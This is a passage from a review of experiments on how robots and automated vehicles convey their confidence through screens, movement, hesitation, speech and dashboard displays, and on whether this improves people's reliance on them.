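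The robot's estimate should have been much more helpful, because it was the real success rate for the task, relabelled as an estimate. Few real robots could give such an accurate one. Before the video, participants were asked whether they agreed that they were confident the robot would succeed. Sheidlower and colleagues counted agreement as a prediction of success and any other answer as a prediction of failure. The estimate was the only kind of information that significantly improved these predictions, and with it people were right 61.9% of the time.

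That is no better than always predicting success, which would have been right about 66% of the time. Predicting success whenever the estimate was above 50% would have been right about 76% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to participants, because they were not asked for a yes-or-no forecast and a neutral answer counted as a prediction of failure. Still, the results don't show that people got the full benefit of information they valued.

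People also make little use of some explanations when they are available. *Co-designing Explainable Robots* led to a working patrol robot, and *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) reports how 31 nursing staff used it. After dealing with an alarm, staff could press a button for more information. They pressed it for 12% of alarms about the robot's own failures, such as getting stuck, but for only 1% of alarms about patients or closed doors, many of which were false. The alarm already showed a picture and a reason, so staff may have had all they needed. They may also have wanted an explanation mainly when they had to fix something.

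The nurses' confidence in their knowledge was also an unreliable guide. They rated how well they understood the robot and answered six multiple-choice questions about how it worked. Before training, their ratings roughly matched their scores. By the tenth week both had risen, but the ratings had risen more, so the nurses overestimated their understanding. Their ratings alone would not have shown this gap.

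Neither of the two main surveys measured reliance. Participants said whether they would trust a robot with a task, but they couldn't stop it or take over, and they lost nothing if they were wrong. Testing whether information about a robot's decisions improves reliance requires an experiment in which some people receive it, others don't, and both groups have to act.

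## Experiments with confidence shown on screens or put into words

A robot can show its confidence on a screen, through its movements or in words. In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) compared the first two in a laboratory task where people had to act on what a real robot arm showed them.

### Pill packages and a robot arm

The researchers told 36 people that a factory mishap might have made some pills defective. In each round, the robot picked up a box of suspect pills, showed how confident it was that the pills were not defective, and put the box in a package. The participant added a box known to be safe, closed the package and put it on one of two piles, "ready for shipment" or "needs additional testing".

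For half of the participants, a phone on the robot's hand displayed an icon array, a grid of 100 small pill boxes. The number of white boxes showed the robot's confidence, and the screen displayed no numerals. For the other half, the robot hovered over the box for longer and carried it more slowly when it was less confident. At 19% confidence it hovered for almost five seconds, at 95% for about a third of a second, and at 100% not at all.

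Each participant packed three batches of ten packages. The robot was 100% confident about every package in one batch, mostly 90–99% confident in another, and mostly 15–25% confident in the third. People shipped an average of 8.4 packages out of ten at 100% confidence, 7.2 at 90–99% and 1.9 at 15–25%. Across all confidence levels, those who watched the robot's movement shipped more than those who had the screen. The table compares the two groups with two simple rules, whose results can be calculated from the experiment's design.

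| Group or rule | Packages shipped out of every ten |
|---|---|
| Ship only at 100% confidence | 3.3 |
| People with the screen | 4.7 |
| Ship at 90% confidence or more | 6.7 |
| People who watched the movement | 7.0 |

Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping as correct only at 100% confidence, because defective pills could harm someone. By that standard, the screen group came closer to shipping the right number of packages overall. But the movement group did better in the 100% batch, where 12 of its 18 members correctly shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of 18 in the screen group. With such small groups, that difference could easily be due to chance.

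The standard makes sense only if testing costs almost nothing. As with the glassware, the right threshold depends on the costs. If shipping a defective box cost 20 times as much as testing a box, people should ship whenever the robot's confidence is above 95%, provided that confidence is well calibrated. The experiment put no cost on testing, but most people with the screen still set themselves a threshold of about 90–95%. With that threshold, many of the shipments that the researchers counted as wrong would be sensible.

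Movement was too coarse for such a threshold. In a preliminary test, 60 people watched videos of the robot and sorted its confidence into levels, with about ten people judging each type of display. Those who saw the icon array were right 79% of the time. Those who saw the version of the movement used in the main experiment were right 67% of the time. They almost always recognized low confidence but got the two higher levels right only about half the time. People in the main experiment's movement group could therefore tell when the robot hesitated, but probably not whether it was 95% or 100% confident. They may have done better in the 100% batch because they shipped whenever it didn't hesitate.

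Several people with the screen became suspicious when it showed 100% for box after box. One wrote that the robot "seemed too confident", and another thought something had gone wrong with it. Six of the 18 changed their minds about a package during this batch, while none of the people who watched the movement did. Schömbs and colleagues treat the distrust as a cause of wrong decisions and suggest that a robot could convey repeated 100% confidence through movement instead.

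But the suspicion was reasonable, because a figure that never changes is uninformative, and *EmbodiedMonitor* found that real systems are often overconfident. Hiding the 100% figure would make people more comfortable without giving them a better reason to rely on the robot.

Neither the type of display nor the level of confidence had a statistically significant effect on trust. The researchers conclude that conveying uncertainty does not affect trust in a robot, but a sample of 36 people is too small to establish that. Every participant saw the robot's confidence in some form, so the experiment did not measure how much they would have trusted it without that information.

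The evidence on understanding is also hard to interpret. After each batch, people estimated the robot's "average uncertainty" as a percentage. For the batch in which the screen had always shown 100% confidence, those who saw it gave an average answer of 76%. Some may have seriously misread the screen, but others may have correctly entered 0, since full confidence means no uncertainty. People also felt they understood the robot slightly less well when its confidence was low than when it was high, and a few with the screen wanted to know how it had arrived at its figures.

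The experiment had no group without a display, so it can't show whether either display improved decisions. The researchers also chose the robot's confidence values in advance, and the pills had no true condition, so the robot could not be right or wrong. Schömbs and colleagues could therefore measure whether people acted on the robot's confidence, but not whether they relied on it appropriately.

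### Delivery robots

In *Visualizing Confidence in Delivery Robots*, Cumbal and colleagues (2025) tested confidence displays on delivery robots in two online studies. According to a summary in *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the displays made the robots seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures. Participants disagreed about whether the displays were useful. Luo, Yu and colleagues found clearer benefits from a confidence display on a car, and they suggest that people care more about a machine's confidence when their safety depends on it.

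A rating of predictability is closer to understanding than to trust or reliance. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes experiments in which people supervised a simulated delivery vehicle that a pursuer could catch. Only some participants received the vehicle's reports of its confidence in itself, but all of them chose whether to approve or cancel each delivery run. They gained when an approved run succeeded, lost heavily when it ended in capture, and lost a little when they cancelled.

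Payments like these penalise both overreliance and underreliance. As in the glassware example, they also set the chance of success above which people should approve a run. A researcher can check each approval against that threshold, and the group without reports shows what people would have done anyway.

Trust differed only slightly between the groups. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* interprets this to mean that people's expectations matched the robot's real abilities on a difficult task, and that the mere presence of the reports did not impress them. The questionnaire alone can't support that reading, since trust would also have changed little if people had ignored the reports.

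### Robots that make mistakes

People can change how much they rely on a robot without a matching change in trust. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai and colleagues had people share control of a mobile robot whose automatic driving became unreliable at different points in a run. They asked about trust repeatedly during the run and gave some participants feedback on the robot's confidence. The feedback changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. Early failures also lowered trust in ways that a questionnaire at the end of the run did not detect.

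In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) studied understanding, trust and behaviour in an online simulation of a reconnaissance mission. A robot scouted buildings and reported whether each seemed safe, and its human teammate decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Some versions of the robot gave only a conclusion, while others added an explanation, such as a confidence percentage or sensor readings. The robot could be wrong, so people had a reason to pay attention to the explanations. Explanations improved people's understanding of the robot, their trust in it and the team's performance, although the effects depended on the explanation's content. These results are more favourable than those of the pill experiment, but nobody in the simulation faced any danger.

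More detail does not always help people catch errors. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright and colleagues, 2016), a US Army study, people guided a convoy using software that suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. According to the summary in Kellij and Kerstholt's *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, people who could see the software's reasoning were more confident about overriding its mistakes, but explanations with too much detail made them more inclined to assume that it was right. This is evidence about reliance because the study measured whether people accepted or rejected advice that was sometimes wrong.

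Kellij and Kerstholt also cite *Trust development in military and civilian human-agent teams* (Kox and colleagues, 2022), in which people searched a simulated house with advice from an artificial teammate. When the advice was wrong, trust could fall less steeply if the teammate had expressed uncertainty beforehand.

Trust can justifiably fall less after a failure if the robot had reported low confidence. When a robot reports 95% confidence and then fails, its user has good reason to doubt its figures, because failure is eight times as likely if the true success rate is 60% than if it is 95% (40% against 5%). A robot that reported 60% should fail four times in ten, so a single failure is no reason to think it was overconfident. But a robot that reported 60% for every task, including those it nearly always completed, would be equally protected from blame, and its reports wouldn't help the user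 decide when to rely on it.

Trust can also recover after a failure for reasons unrelated to how well the robot works. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people do two tasks modelled on construction work with a four-legged robot. The robot delivered bricks in one task and counted them in the other. Trust dropped sharply when the robot failed. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, which restored 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

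People regained trust mostly in how the robot communicated, and only partly in its competence. This distinction makes sense, because an apology doesn't show whether the next attempt will succeed. People who hand over the next job because of an apology may rely on the robot more than its performance justifies. A warning before the task would at least let them decide which jobs to do themselves.

### What "likely" means

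A robot that talks may use a word such as "likely" instead of a percentage. Even organisations that carefully define these words give them different meanings. The table compares the scale used by US intelligence agencies with that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

| Expression | US intelligence agencies | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
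| "Likely" | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| "Very likely" | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| "Almost certain" or "virtually certain" | 95–99% | 99–100% |

Readers don't necessarily follow either scale. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities the phrases in IPCC sentences conveyed. The answers were generally less extreme than the official definitions, and many people took "very likely" to mean well below 90%. The answers were closer to the definitions when the sentences included the numbers as well as the phrases.

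This test measured how people understood written sentences about climate, not how they relied on robots, but the same problem could easily arise with a robot at home. In the glassware example, the owner should leave the robot alone only when its chance of success is above about 92%. If the robot says it will "very likely" succeed, an owner who takes this to mean 95% will leave the room, while one who takes it to mean 80% will stay and supervise.

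Words can still work if they separate the cases that call for different actions. A robot whose tasks succeed either 95% or 50% of the time could say "I'll almost certainly manage this" for the first kind and "this could go either way" for the second. Most owners would know when to stay with the robot, even if they couldn't state the probabilities. When the chance of success is close to the threshold for staying, it would be safer for the robot to give the number too.

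Grammar may matter as well as vocabulary when a system expresses uncertainty. Kellij and Kerstholt cite research on a text-based assistant in which the first-person "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's confidence in the system, while the impersonal "It's not clear, but" did not.

### A care robot that contradicts its user

A robot may also have to explain why its information conflicts with what a person remembers. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of Furhat, a robot with a humanlike face, acting as a family's healthcare assistant. The robot announced that it was 4 pm and time for the user's medication, but the user remembered the time as 5 pm. Participants imagined themselves as the user and chose what to do.

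In half of the videos, the robot only stated its information. In the other half, it also explained its records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account, and said that the latest schedule gave the time as 4 pm. The researchers call the second version more transparent, although the robot explained where its information came from and did not say how likely that information was to be right. They also varied how sociable the robot was, which had no significant effect on people's choices.

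The explanation greatly changed what people thought had happened. The table lists the reasons that participants most often chose as the most likely. The last column gives the number of people choosing each reason who would follow the robot's advice, with both versions of the robot combined.

| Most likely reason for the conflict | Robot without explanation | Robot with explanation | Would follow the robot |
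|---|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake, such as misremembering | 50% | 22% | 87% |
| The robot malfunctioned or had the wrong information | 20% | 19% | 46% |
| Someone else changed the information | 5% | 35% | 34% |
| The clocks changed | 13% | 6% | 63% |

The reasons in the second and third rows both suggest that the robot might be wrong, yet many people who gave them would still have taken the medication at 4 pm. Overall, 113 of the 176 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the user's. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to overtrust the robot.

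That conclusion is too strong, because the video never shows which time was correct. It would be 4 pm if a doctor had asked a relative to update the schedule, but 5 pm if a child had changed it by accident. Following the robot could therefore have been appropriate reliance or overreliance.

The explanation had no statistically significant effect on people's decisions. Of those who heard it, 59% chose the robot's time, compared with 69% of those who did not hear it. With 88 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 24 percentage points, so the study is too small to rule out a useful effect or a harmful one. Trust did not differ significantly either. People did not rate the robot that explained its records as clearly more transparent, although their answers show they had taken in what it told them.

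A more useful message would probably say what the robot is unsure about and how to resolve it. For example, the robot could say that the schedule had changed, that it didn't know who had authorised the change, and that the user should check with the doctor or pharmacist first. The user could then confirm the correct time instead of choosing between two unverified ones.

### Reliability figures and humanlike language

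Kellij and Kerstholt, who both work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested reliability figures and humanlike language together. Their experiment used a chatbot, but a robot could give the same information in the same words. They showed 606 people a video in which a first responder asked the chatbot about a fire in a building. Some participants were told nothing about its reliability. Others were told in advance that it was right about 75% of the time. A third group was told this too and also saw colours in its answers, dark blue for statements it was about 75% certain of and light blue for those it was about 25% certain of. In each group, half saw a chatbot with humanlike language and half saw one that wrote more like a machine.

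The averages below combine both styles of language:

| Information about reliability | Remembered receiving it | Estimate of reliability | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 69% | 5.0 |
| "About 75% correct" | 51% | 70% | 4.7 |
| The same, plus colours | 62% | 71% | 4.8 |

Kellij and Kerstholt conclude that neither the reliability information nor the humanlike language significantly affected trust. Two results in the table may explain why the reliability information had no significant effect. About half of the people given only the general figure did not remember receiving any reliability information. People who received none guessed that the chatbot was about 69% reliable, so the stated figure of 75% was close to what people already expected. The same message might have had a larger effect if people had expected the chatbot to be nearly perfect.

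Trust was slightly lower among people who received the general figure than among those who received no figure. The paper's test statistic and p-value for the overall effect of reliability information don't match, so it is unclear whether that effect is significant at the usual threshold. Either way, a difference of about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale is small.

The humanlike language may not have been humanlike enough to matter, since people rated that chatbot only slightly more human than the machine-like one (3.1 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). The style did seem to affect memory. When the chatbot used humanlike language, people who received reliability information scored about 5 out of 7 on questions about the video and instructions, compared with 5.6 for those who received none. With machine-like language, the information made no significant difference. Kellij and Kerstholt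 want to see this result repeated before anyone relies on it, but it suggests that a message about uncertainty can distract people from the facts they need.

Participants also rated how likely they were to send a team into the building, wait for help or do nothing. The reliability information did not significantly change these intentions, and the video never showed what happened next, so no choice was right or wrong. The ratings also covered the whole conversation, so they can't show whether people gave less weight to the light-blue statements and checked them before sending anyone inside, as the colours were meant to encourage.

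## Experiments with hesitation and other movement

People working near a robot may be unable to watch a screen or hear a voice over machinery, but they can usually see the robot move. In *Gesture, Gaze, Touch, and Hesitation*, Hart, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) therefore looked for wordless signals that factory robots could use. Movement needs no extra hardware, but people in the pill-packing experiment read it less precisely than a screen.

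### Reaching for the same object

When two people reach for the same thing, one of them often stops short and lets the other go first. Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, turned this movement into a design for robot arms. Two students sat at a small table with motion sensors on their right arms, and touched a shared sponge whenever they heard a tone in their headphones. Moon used such recordings to extract the acceleration pattern typical of a hesitation. Moon defined this pattern, the Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile, by a fixed set of ratios between the accelerations and their timing.

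Moon compared three ways for a robot to respond when a person reached for the same object: carry on and collide, avoid the person with an ordinary robotic movement, or hesitate as a person would. Hart and colleagues report that 58 people who watched videos recognised the humanlike version as hesitation. So did 24 people who reached for a container of parts alongside a real robot arm. However, Moon found no significant difference between humanlike hesitation and abrupt stops in how well the person and robot worked together, or in people's opinion of the robot.

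People also answer each other's hesitations, for example by pausing and then reaching again. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (Moon, Hashmi and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that lets a robot take part in this exchange, and tests it against a robot that simply stops. Moon's *Negotiating with robots* describes such a system, and in experiments with it, the exchange settled conflicts faster and significantly improved the result of the shared task. So hesitation does not always slow work down. But these gestures settle who goes first, so they do not necessarily show that the robot is uncertain about its next move.

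### Timing and confidence

Changes in timing alone can make a robot look unsure. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, showed 40 people videos of an arm carrying a cup along the same path at two speeds, with and without a pause. The pause made the robot seem less confident, but also less competent and less natural. Slower movement also made the robot seem less confident, and the cup seem heavier. Someone who sees a robot carry a cup slowly therefore can't tell whether the robot is unsure of its grip or the cup is heavy.

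Zhou and colleagues also propose a model of why slow movement looks unsure. The onlooker assumes that the robot collects information as it moves, and sees better when it moves slowly. Precision, the inverse of variance, measures how much the robot knows:

final precision = initial precision + information collected on the way

cost = k × duration + 1 / final precision

The onlooker expects the robot to choose a timing that keeps the cost low. Suppose a slower approach adds 1 to the precision. A robot that starts with a precision of 0.5 reduces the second part of its cost from 2 to about 0.67, while one that starts with a precision of 1 reduces it only from 1 to 0.5. The less certain robot gains more from slowing down, so an onlooker who sees a robot slow down infers that it started out unsure.

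The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings of eight timings, compared with about 0.3 when the researchers fitted it to random ratings. They chose its settings to fit those same eight timings, so it still needs a test on new ones.

A robot can also adjust its timing to a confidence score as it works. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, tried this with an arm that moved puzzle pieces in response to spoken German. Its confidence about which piece the speaker meant was the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest pieces. The arm moved faster when it was more confident, and waited above a piece for

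3 seconds × (1 − confidence)

If the robot gave one piece a 60% probability and the next most likely piece 20%, its confidence was 0.4 and it waited 1.8 seconds, during which the speaker could correct it. In a second version, the arm always moved at the same speed and waited 1.5 seconds, but the speaker could still correct it.

Eleven observers watched videos of both versions and rated how confident the robot seemed after each piece. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with the robot's internal confidence when its timing followed that confidence, and at 0.40 when it didn't. They judged the robot's understanding of the speaker about equally accurately in both versions, probably because corrections made misunderstandings obvious. The adjusted timing seems to have added information specifically about confidence, but the group was very small, and none of the observers worked with the robot.

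Part of what they saw also reflected elapsed time rather than measured doubt. When the robot was waiting to hear where to put a piece, its confidence stayed at 1 for four seconds after its last action and then fell steadily until ten seconds had passed. Hough and Schlangen found this good enough for their purposes, but it meant that the robot would also have looked less sure if a speaker had paused to cough.

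### Showing a failed attempt

A slow or hesitant movement doesn't show what the problem is. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements that show both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. If a cup is too heavy, for example, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and heaves its elbow upwards. The method works as follows:

1. The robot carries out the task until its hand can go no further.
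2. With the hand fixed in place, software searches for a smooth movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base copy what the hand would have done.
3. The robot makes this movement quickly, returns more slowly, and repeats the sequence twice.

The search gives each part of the body a score:

distance it moves × distance the hand should have moved × (cos θ)³

Here θ is the angle between the two movements. Moving the elbow 30 degrees off course scores about 65% as much as moving it the same distance in the right direction. Kwon and colleagues also tried copying the joint angles of a successful lift, but this made the elbow go down, which didn't look like lifting.

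An experiment with 120 people used videos of a robot attempting five impossible tasks, including pushing an immovable shelf and opening a locked cabinet. Half the participants saw the new movements, and half saw the robot repeat the failing action. Of those who saw the new movements, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated action. Participants found the correct cause harder to recognise. Its average rank among five options was 2.0 with the new movements and 3.0 with the repeated action. One of the incorrect options was that the robot was too weak, which looks the same as a cup being too heavy.

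People also rated the robot with the new movements as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it, although both robots had failed every time. The trust rating can't show whether people would rely on the robot for the right jobs. The method also applies only when something blocks the robot's hand. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their movements can't express problems with perception or grasping, so a robot couldn't use them to show that it can't tell a glass from its reflection.

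### Commitment and vigilance

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, address doubts about perception directly. They describe a robot's behaviour along two dimensions, each ranging from −1 to 1. Commitment is how far the robot moves towards or away from its goal. Vigilance is how much of its movement goes into checking its surroundings.

They calculate both from Laban Movement Analysis, a vocabulary for describing human movement. Commitment is a weighted average of force and suddenness, and vigilance is a weighted average of how controlled the movement is and how widely attention roams. Five combinations give five states:

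| State | Commitment | Vigilance | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | −1 | Goes straight to the target |
| Curiosity | 1 | 1 | Approaches while looking from several angles |
| Hesitance | About 0 | About 0 | Advances, stops and backs away |
| Fear | −1 | 1 | Withdraws and keeps watch |
| Inactivity | −1 | −1 | Does nothing |

To turn these states into movement, Bector and colleagues split the velocity of the robot's hand into two parts. If **v** is the velocity, **g** the line from the hand to the target and **ĝ** the direction of that line, then

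progress towards the target = **v** · **ĝ**

turning rate around the target = sideways speed / length of **g**

Suppose a robot's hand is 50 cm from a cup and moves at 10 cm per second, at an angle. It might move toward the cup at 8 cm per second and sideways at 6 cm per second (8² + 6² = 10²). The sideways motion changes its view of the cup by 6/50 = 0.12 radians, or about 7 degrees, per second. The motion toward the cup corresponds to commitment and the sideways motion to vigilance, and a controller can set them separately.

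Five basic movements follow from this split:

| Movement | Progress towards the target | Movement around the target |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Forwards | None |
| Pause | None | None |
| Retreat | Backwards | None |
| Probe | None | Sideways or up and down |
| Twitch | None | None, but the arm's joints move |

Many robot arms have a spare joint, so the arm can twitch while its hand stays in place and keeps facing the target. A slow, large twitch looks like a tilt of the head, and a fast, small one looks like a shiver.

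The researchers combined these movements into four animations of a robot arm approaching an object, leaving out inactivity because it produces no movement. They showed all four together to 55 people, who described each in their own words and then chose from the four states, "none" and "other".

| Animation | Main features | Chose the intended state |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Fast approach, one pause | 47 (85%) |
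| Curious | Two pauses, 20-degree looks to the side | 29 (53%) |
| Hesitant | Slow approach, five pauses, three short retreats | 34 (62%) |
| Fearful | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat, a shiver | 38 (69%) |

The 17% accuracy expected from random choices among six options is too low a baseline because, as Bector and colleagues point out, people could assign some labels by elimination. Someone who recognised only the confident and fearful arms and guessed which of the others was curious would be right half the time, close to the 53% accuracy observed for curiosity. The descriptions people wrote before seeing the options are better evidence that the movements conveyed roughly the intended states. The most frequent words in them were "confident", "curious", "confused" and "scared".

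Thirteen people mistook the curious arm for a hesitant one, probably because both paused repeatedly. Such mistakes could matter in practice, because a hesitant robot may need help, while a curious one is collecting the information it needs and may do best if people leave it alone.

In a second test, people compared pairs of animations that differed in one feature and chose the one that expressed the state more strongly. Thirteen of the 20 changes produced a clear preference. Fifty-four people said an arm seemed more hesitant when it retreated five times than when it retreated once, and one person said it seemed less hesitant. Longer pauses also made an arm seem more hesitant, but a faster retreat made no clear difference.

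This shows that people can rank two degrees of hesitation when they see them side by side. An owner normally sees one movement at a time and has to judge whether it means a 60% or a 90% chance of success. Participants in these tests never had to make that judgement. In the glassware example, the owner should supervise when the chance of success is below about 92%. An impression of "somewhat hesitant" would not be precise enough for that decision unless the robot moved very differently above and below 92%.

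Researchers may be able to produce finer gradations of hesitancy from examples. For *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) asked 14 dancers to express slight, significant and extreme hesitancy. Eleven of them guided a robot arm by hand towards a Jenga tower, a stack of wooden blocks that falls easily, producing 66 recordings. There are also 84 recordings of the dancers' own reaches and 70 of whole-body movements, though the whole-body recordings show only extreme hesitancy. Engineers could use the recordings to train a robot with a "hesitancy slider". The recordings are labelled by what the dancers meant to express, and nobody has yet tested whether onlookers see the same three levels.

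### When hesitation misleads

Bangalore Raghu and colleagues warn that a robot's pause can look like caution in one setting and like a malfunction, inefficiency or an obstruction in another. Uneven braking by an automated car could be misread in the same way. The study by Bector and colleagues can't show how often people mistake hesitation for a malfunction, because "malfunction" was not among the options. A shiver seems an especially risky signal because a loose joint or a badly tuned motor might also make an arm shake.

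Hesitation also takes time. The hesitant arm in the animations stood still for about 8.4 seconds in total and the confident one for 1.7, not counting the extra time for retreats and a slower approach. At home, seven seconds before lifting a vase is a minor delay if the owner uses them to step in. On an assembly line where each job takes 30 seconds, it would add more than a fifth to the time per job. The delay is easier to justify if the robot spends it looking at the object from another angle, because the movement then reduces the uncertainty it expresses.

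The more serious problem is that a robot can express uncertainty it has not measured. Bector and colleagues set every pause and retreat by hand, and their model does not yet calculate them from what the robot perceives. Doing so would require a confidence signal that works on real robots, where such signals have often been weak.

The glassware example shows how much this matters. Suppose the owner supervises whenever the robot hesitates. If it hesitates on exactly the tasks with a 50% chance of success, the owner gets the same 0.63 per task as with accurate confidence figures. If it hesitates on a random third of tasks, the value is

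(1/3 × 0.5) + (2/3 × −0.2) ≈ 0.03

That is far worse than the 0.5 from supervising every task. The owner recognises every hesitation in both cases, so a perfect recognition rate in a video study would be compatible with either result.

Some studies come a little closer to measuring reliance. Bector and colleagues cite work by van den Brule and others in which wordless warnings before poor performance gave people more appropriate expectations of a robot. They also cite a 2025 study in which viewers thought hesitant robot arms were less likely to succeed. These findings concern people's expectations, not their decisions about whether to rely on the robot. A direct test would let people take over from a robot that sometimes fails, penalize both breakages and needless interventions, and compare hesitation that follows the robot's measured confidence with random hesitation.

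### Hesitant speech

When a talking robot hesitates with an "um", listeners may hear reluctance. If someone invited to a party says "um, I'll tell you later", people often conclude that they won't come. Chen and Yao (2025), in *To 'errr' is robot*, tested whether the same happens with robots. They showed 63 people videos of a humanoid robot answering a person's questions and requests, sometimes fluently and sometimes with hesitations, and then tested what the viewers remembered. Viewers were significantly more likely to remember a reply as a refusal if the robot had hesitated. Another 59 people heard the same conversations between two humans and showed the same bias, with no detectable difference in size.

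An owner who asks a robot to carry the vase and hears "um, I can try" may therefore remember that it refused, and carry the vase alone even if the robot would probably have succeeded. That would be underreliance, though the experiment tested memory, not whether people would use the robot. A fluent sentence such as "I can do it, but I may drop it" would probably be safer, because it separates the robot's willingness from its chance of success.

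### Expressive robots that make mistakes

Nods, gestures and eye contact make a robot more engaging, but they don't usually indicate whether it is right. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science Robotics*, examined what happens when such a robot starts to make mistakes. Drexel University describes the experiment in *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. Fifty men talked face to face with the humanoid robot Pepper, which a hidden person controlled from a script. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half of the men, but stayed still while using the same words with the rest.

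Each man chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and ranked five paintings. Pepper then argued for a different item and criticised the ranking. The researchers counted how often the man changed his decision to match the robot's suggestion. After two sessions without errors, Pepper began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and give illogical reasons. Trust in both versions of the robot fell sharply, and the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half.

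The evidence that expressiveness makes a robot's errors more damaging is weaker. Topoglu and colleagues conclude that expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust. But in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), four members of the same team, write that errors reduced the robot's influence and people's trust in it whether or not it was expressive. They also write that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded.

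The argument for a greater burden relies partly on a chain of correlations. With the expressive robot, stronger coupling between two brain regions was correlated with higher oxytocin, a hormone. Higher oxytocin was correlated with lower trust, and lower trust with less influence. The team calls this analysis exploratory, and further checks, including one that varied the order of the sessions, supported it only weakly.

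The fall in influence may not have been harmful, since it is reasonable to give less weight to a robot whose reasons have stopped making sense. The experiment can't show whether people relied on Pepper appropriately, because there is no correct ranking of paintings by preference. The participants learned that Pepper's reasons were faulty only after the errors had begun. Its gestures and nods gave no warning, because the script did not link these movements to the quality of its advice.

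## Experiments with automated vehicles

Driving simulators let researchers study how people respond to an automated car's mistakes without risking injury. Most simulator experiments with drivers assume conditional automation, in which the car drives itself and the driver may do something else, such as read, but must take over when the car signals. Because simulators record where drivers look and how they take over, these experiments come closer to measuring reliance than most experiments with robot arms or humanoids.

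### Takeover as a measure of reliance

The simplest measure is takeover time, the delay between the car's request and the driver's first use of the wheel or pedals. Takeover time alone can mislead, because a driver who swerves after one second without checking the next lane may hit a car that one who looked around for two seconds would have avoided. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator study that combines three levels of traffic with three distracting tasks, also measures how well drivers take over, both objectively and in their own judgement.

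To judge how well a driver took over, researchers record the minimum time to collision, which is the fewest seconds the car was from hitting the obstacle, given its speed at that moment. Strong sideways acceleration is also a sign of a poor takeover, because it means the driver swerved.

Takeover performance mainly shows how ready drivers were to take control. A takeover request makes it clear that the car needs help, so drivers need little judgement to follow it. Their reliance is easier to see before the request, in how long they look away from the road. Looking away is appropriate while the car is driving well but is overreliance when the car is about to fail, so researchers have to compare drivers' gaze with the car's performance at the time.

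Asking drivers how much they trust the car is no substitute for measuring their behaviour. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021), 42 people watched 30 videos of takeover situations, with a system that was 95%, 80% or 70% accurate. Some participants initially trusted the system too much and others too little. Both groups quickly adjusted their reported trust to match the system's accuracy, but their behaviour still depended on their initial trust.

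### Uncertainty displays for drivers

Two early simulator studies found that uncertainty displays helped drivers take over, but one found that the displays increased trust and the other that they reduced it. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, showed an uncertain-looking face on the dashboard when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the face had more time left before a collision. They also trusted the car more. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show how certain the car was. Drivers with the bars spent longer on other tasks but took over faster than drivers without them. They also trusted the car less.

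Helldin's drivers reported less trust but looked away more, a combination that trust ratings alone could not have revealed. This could be a good result if the bars helped them choose safe moments to look away.

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) measured more of the steps between seeing a display and safely taking over the car. Its 34 participants searched for shapes on a tablet while a simulated self-driving car took them along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes. Fog cut visibility to between about 1,000 and 91 metres. Half the participants saw an animated heartbeat on the dashboard, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear conditions to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen flashed red whenever the rate went up.

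At the end, the car approached a stopped vehicle in thick fog and asked the driver to take over when it was 7 seconds from a collision. At 70 mph, a car covers 91 metres in about 3 seconds, so drivers who waited until they could see the stopped vehicle would have had very little time.

| Average result | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 1.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
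| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Takeover time | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the difference in takeover time is not. Reacting 0.3 seconds faster would also not explain most of the extra safety margin. The display group probably did better because they already knew more about what was around them. When the researchers froze the simulation midway and asked drivers about the traffic, this group gave more correct answers.

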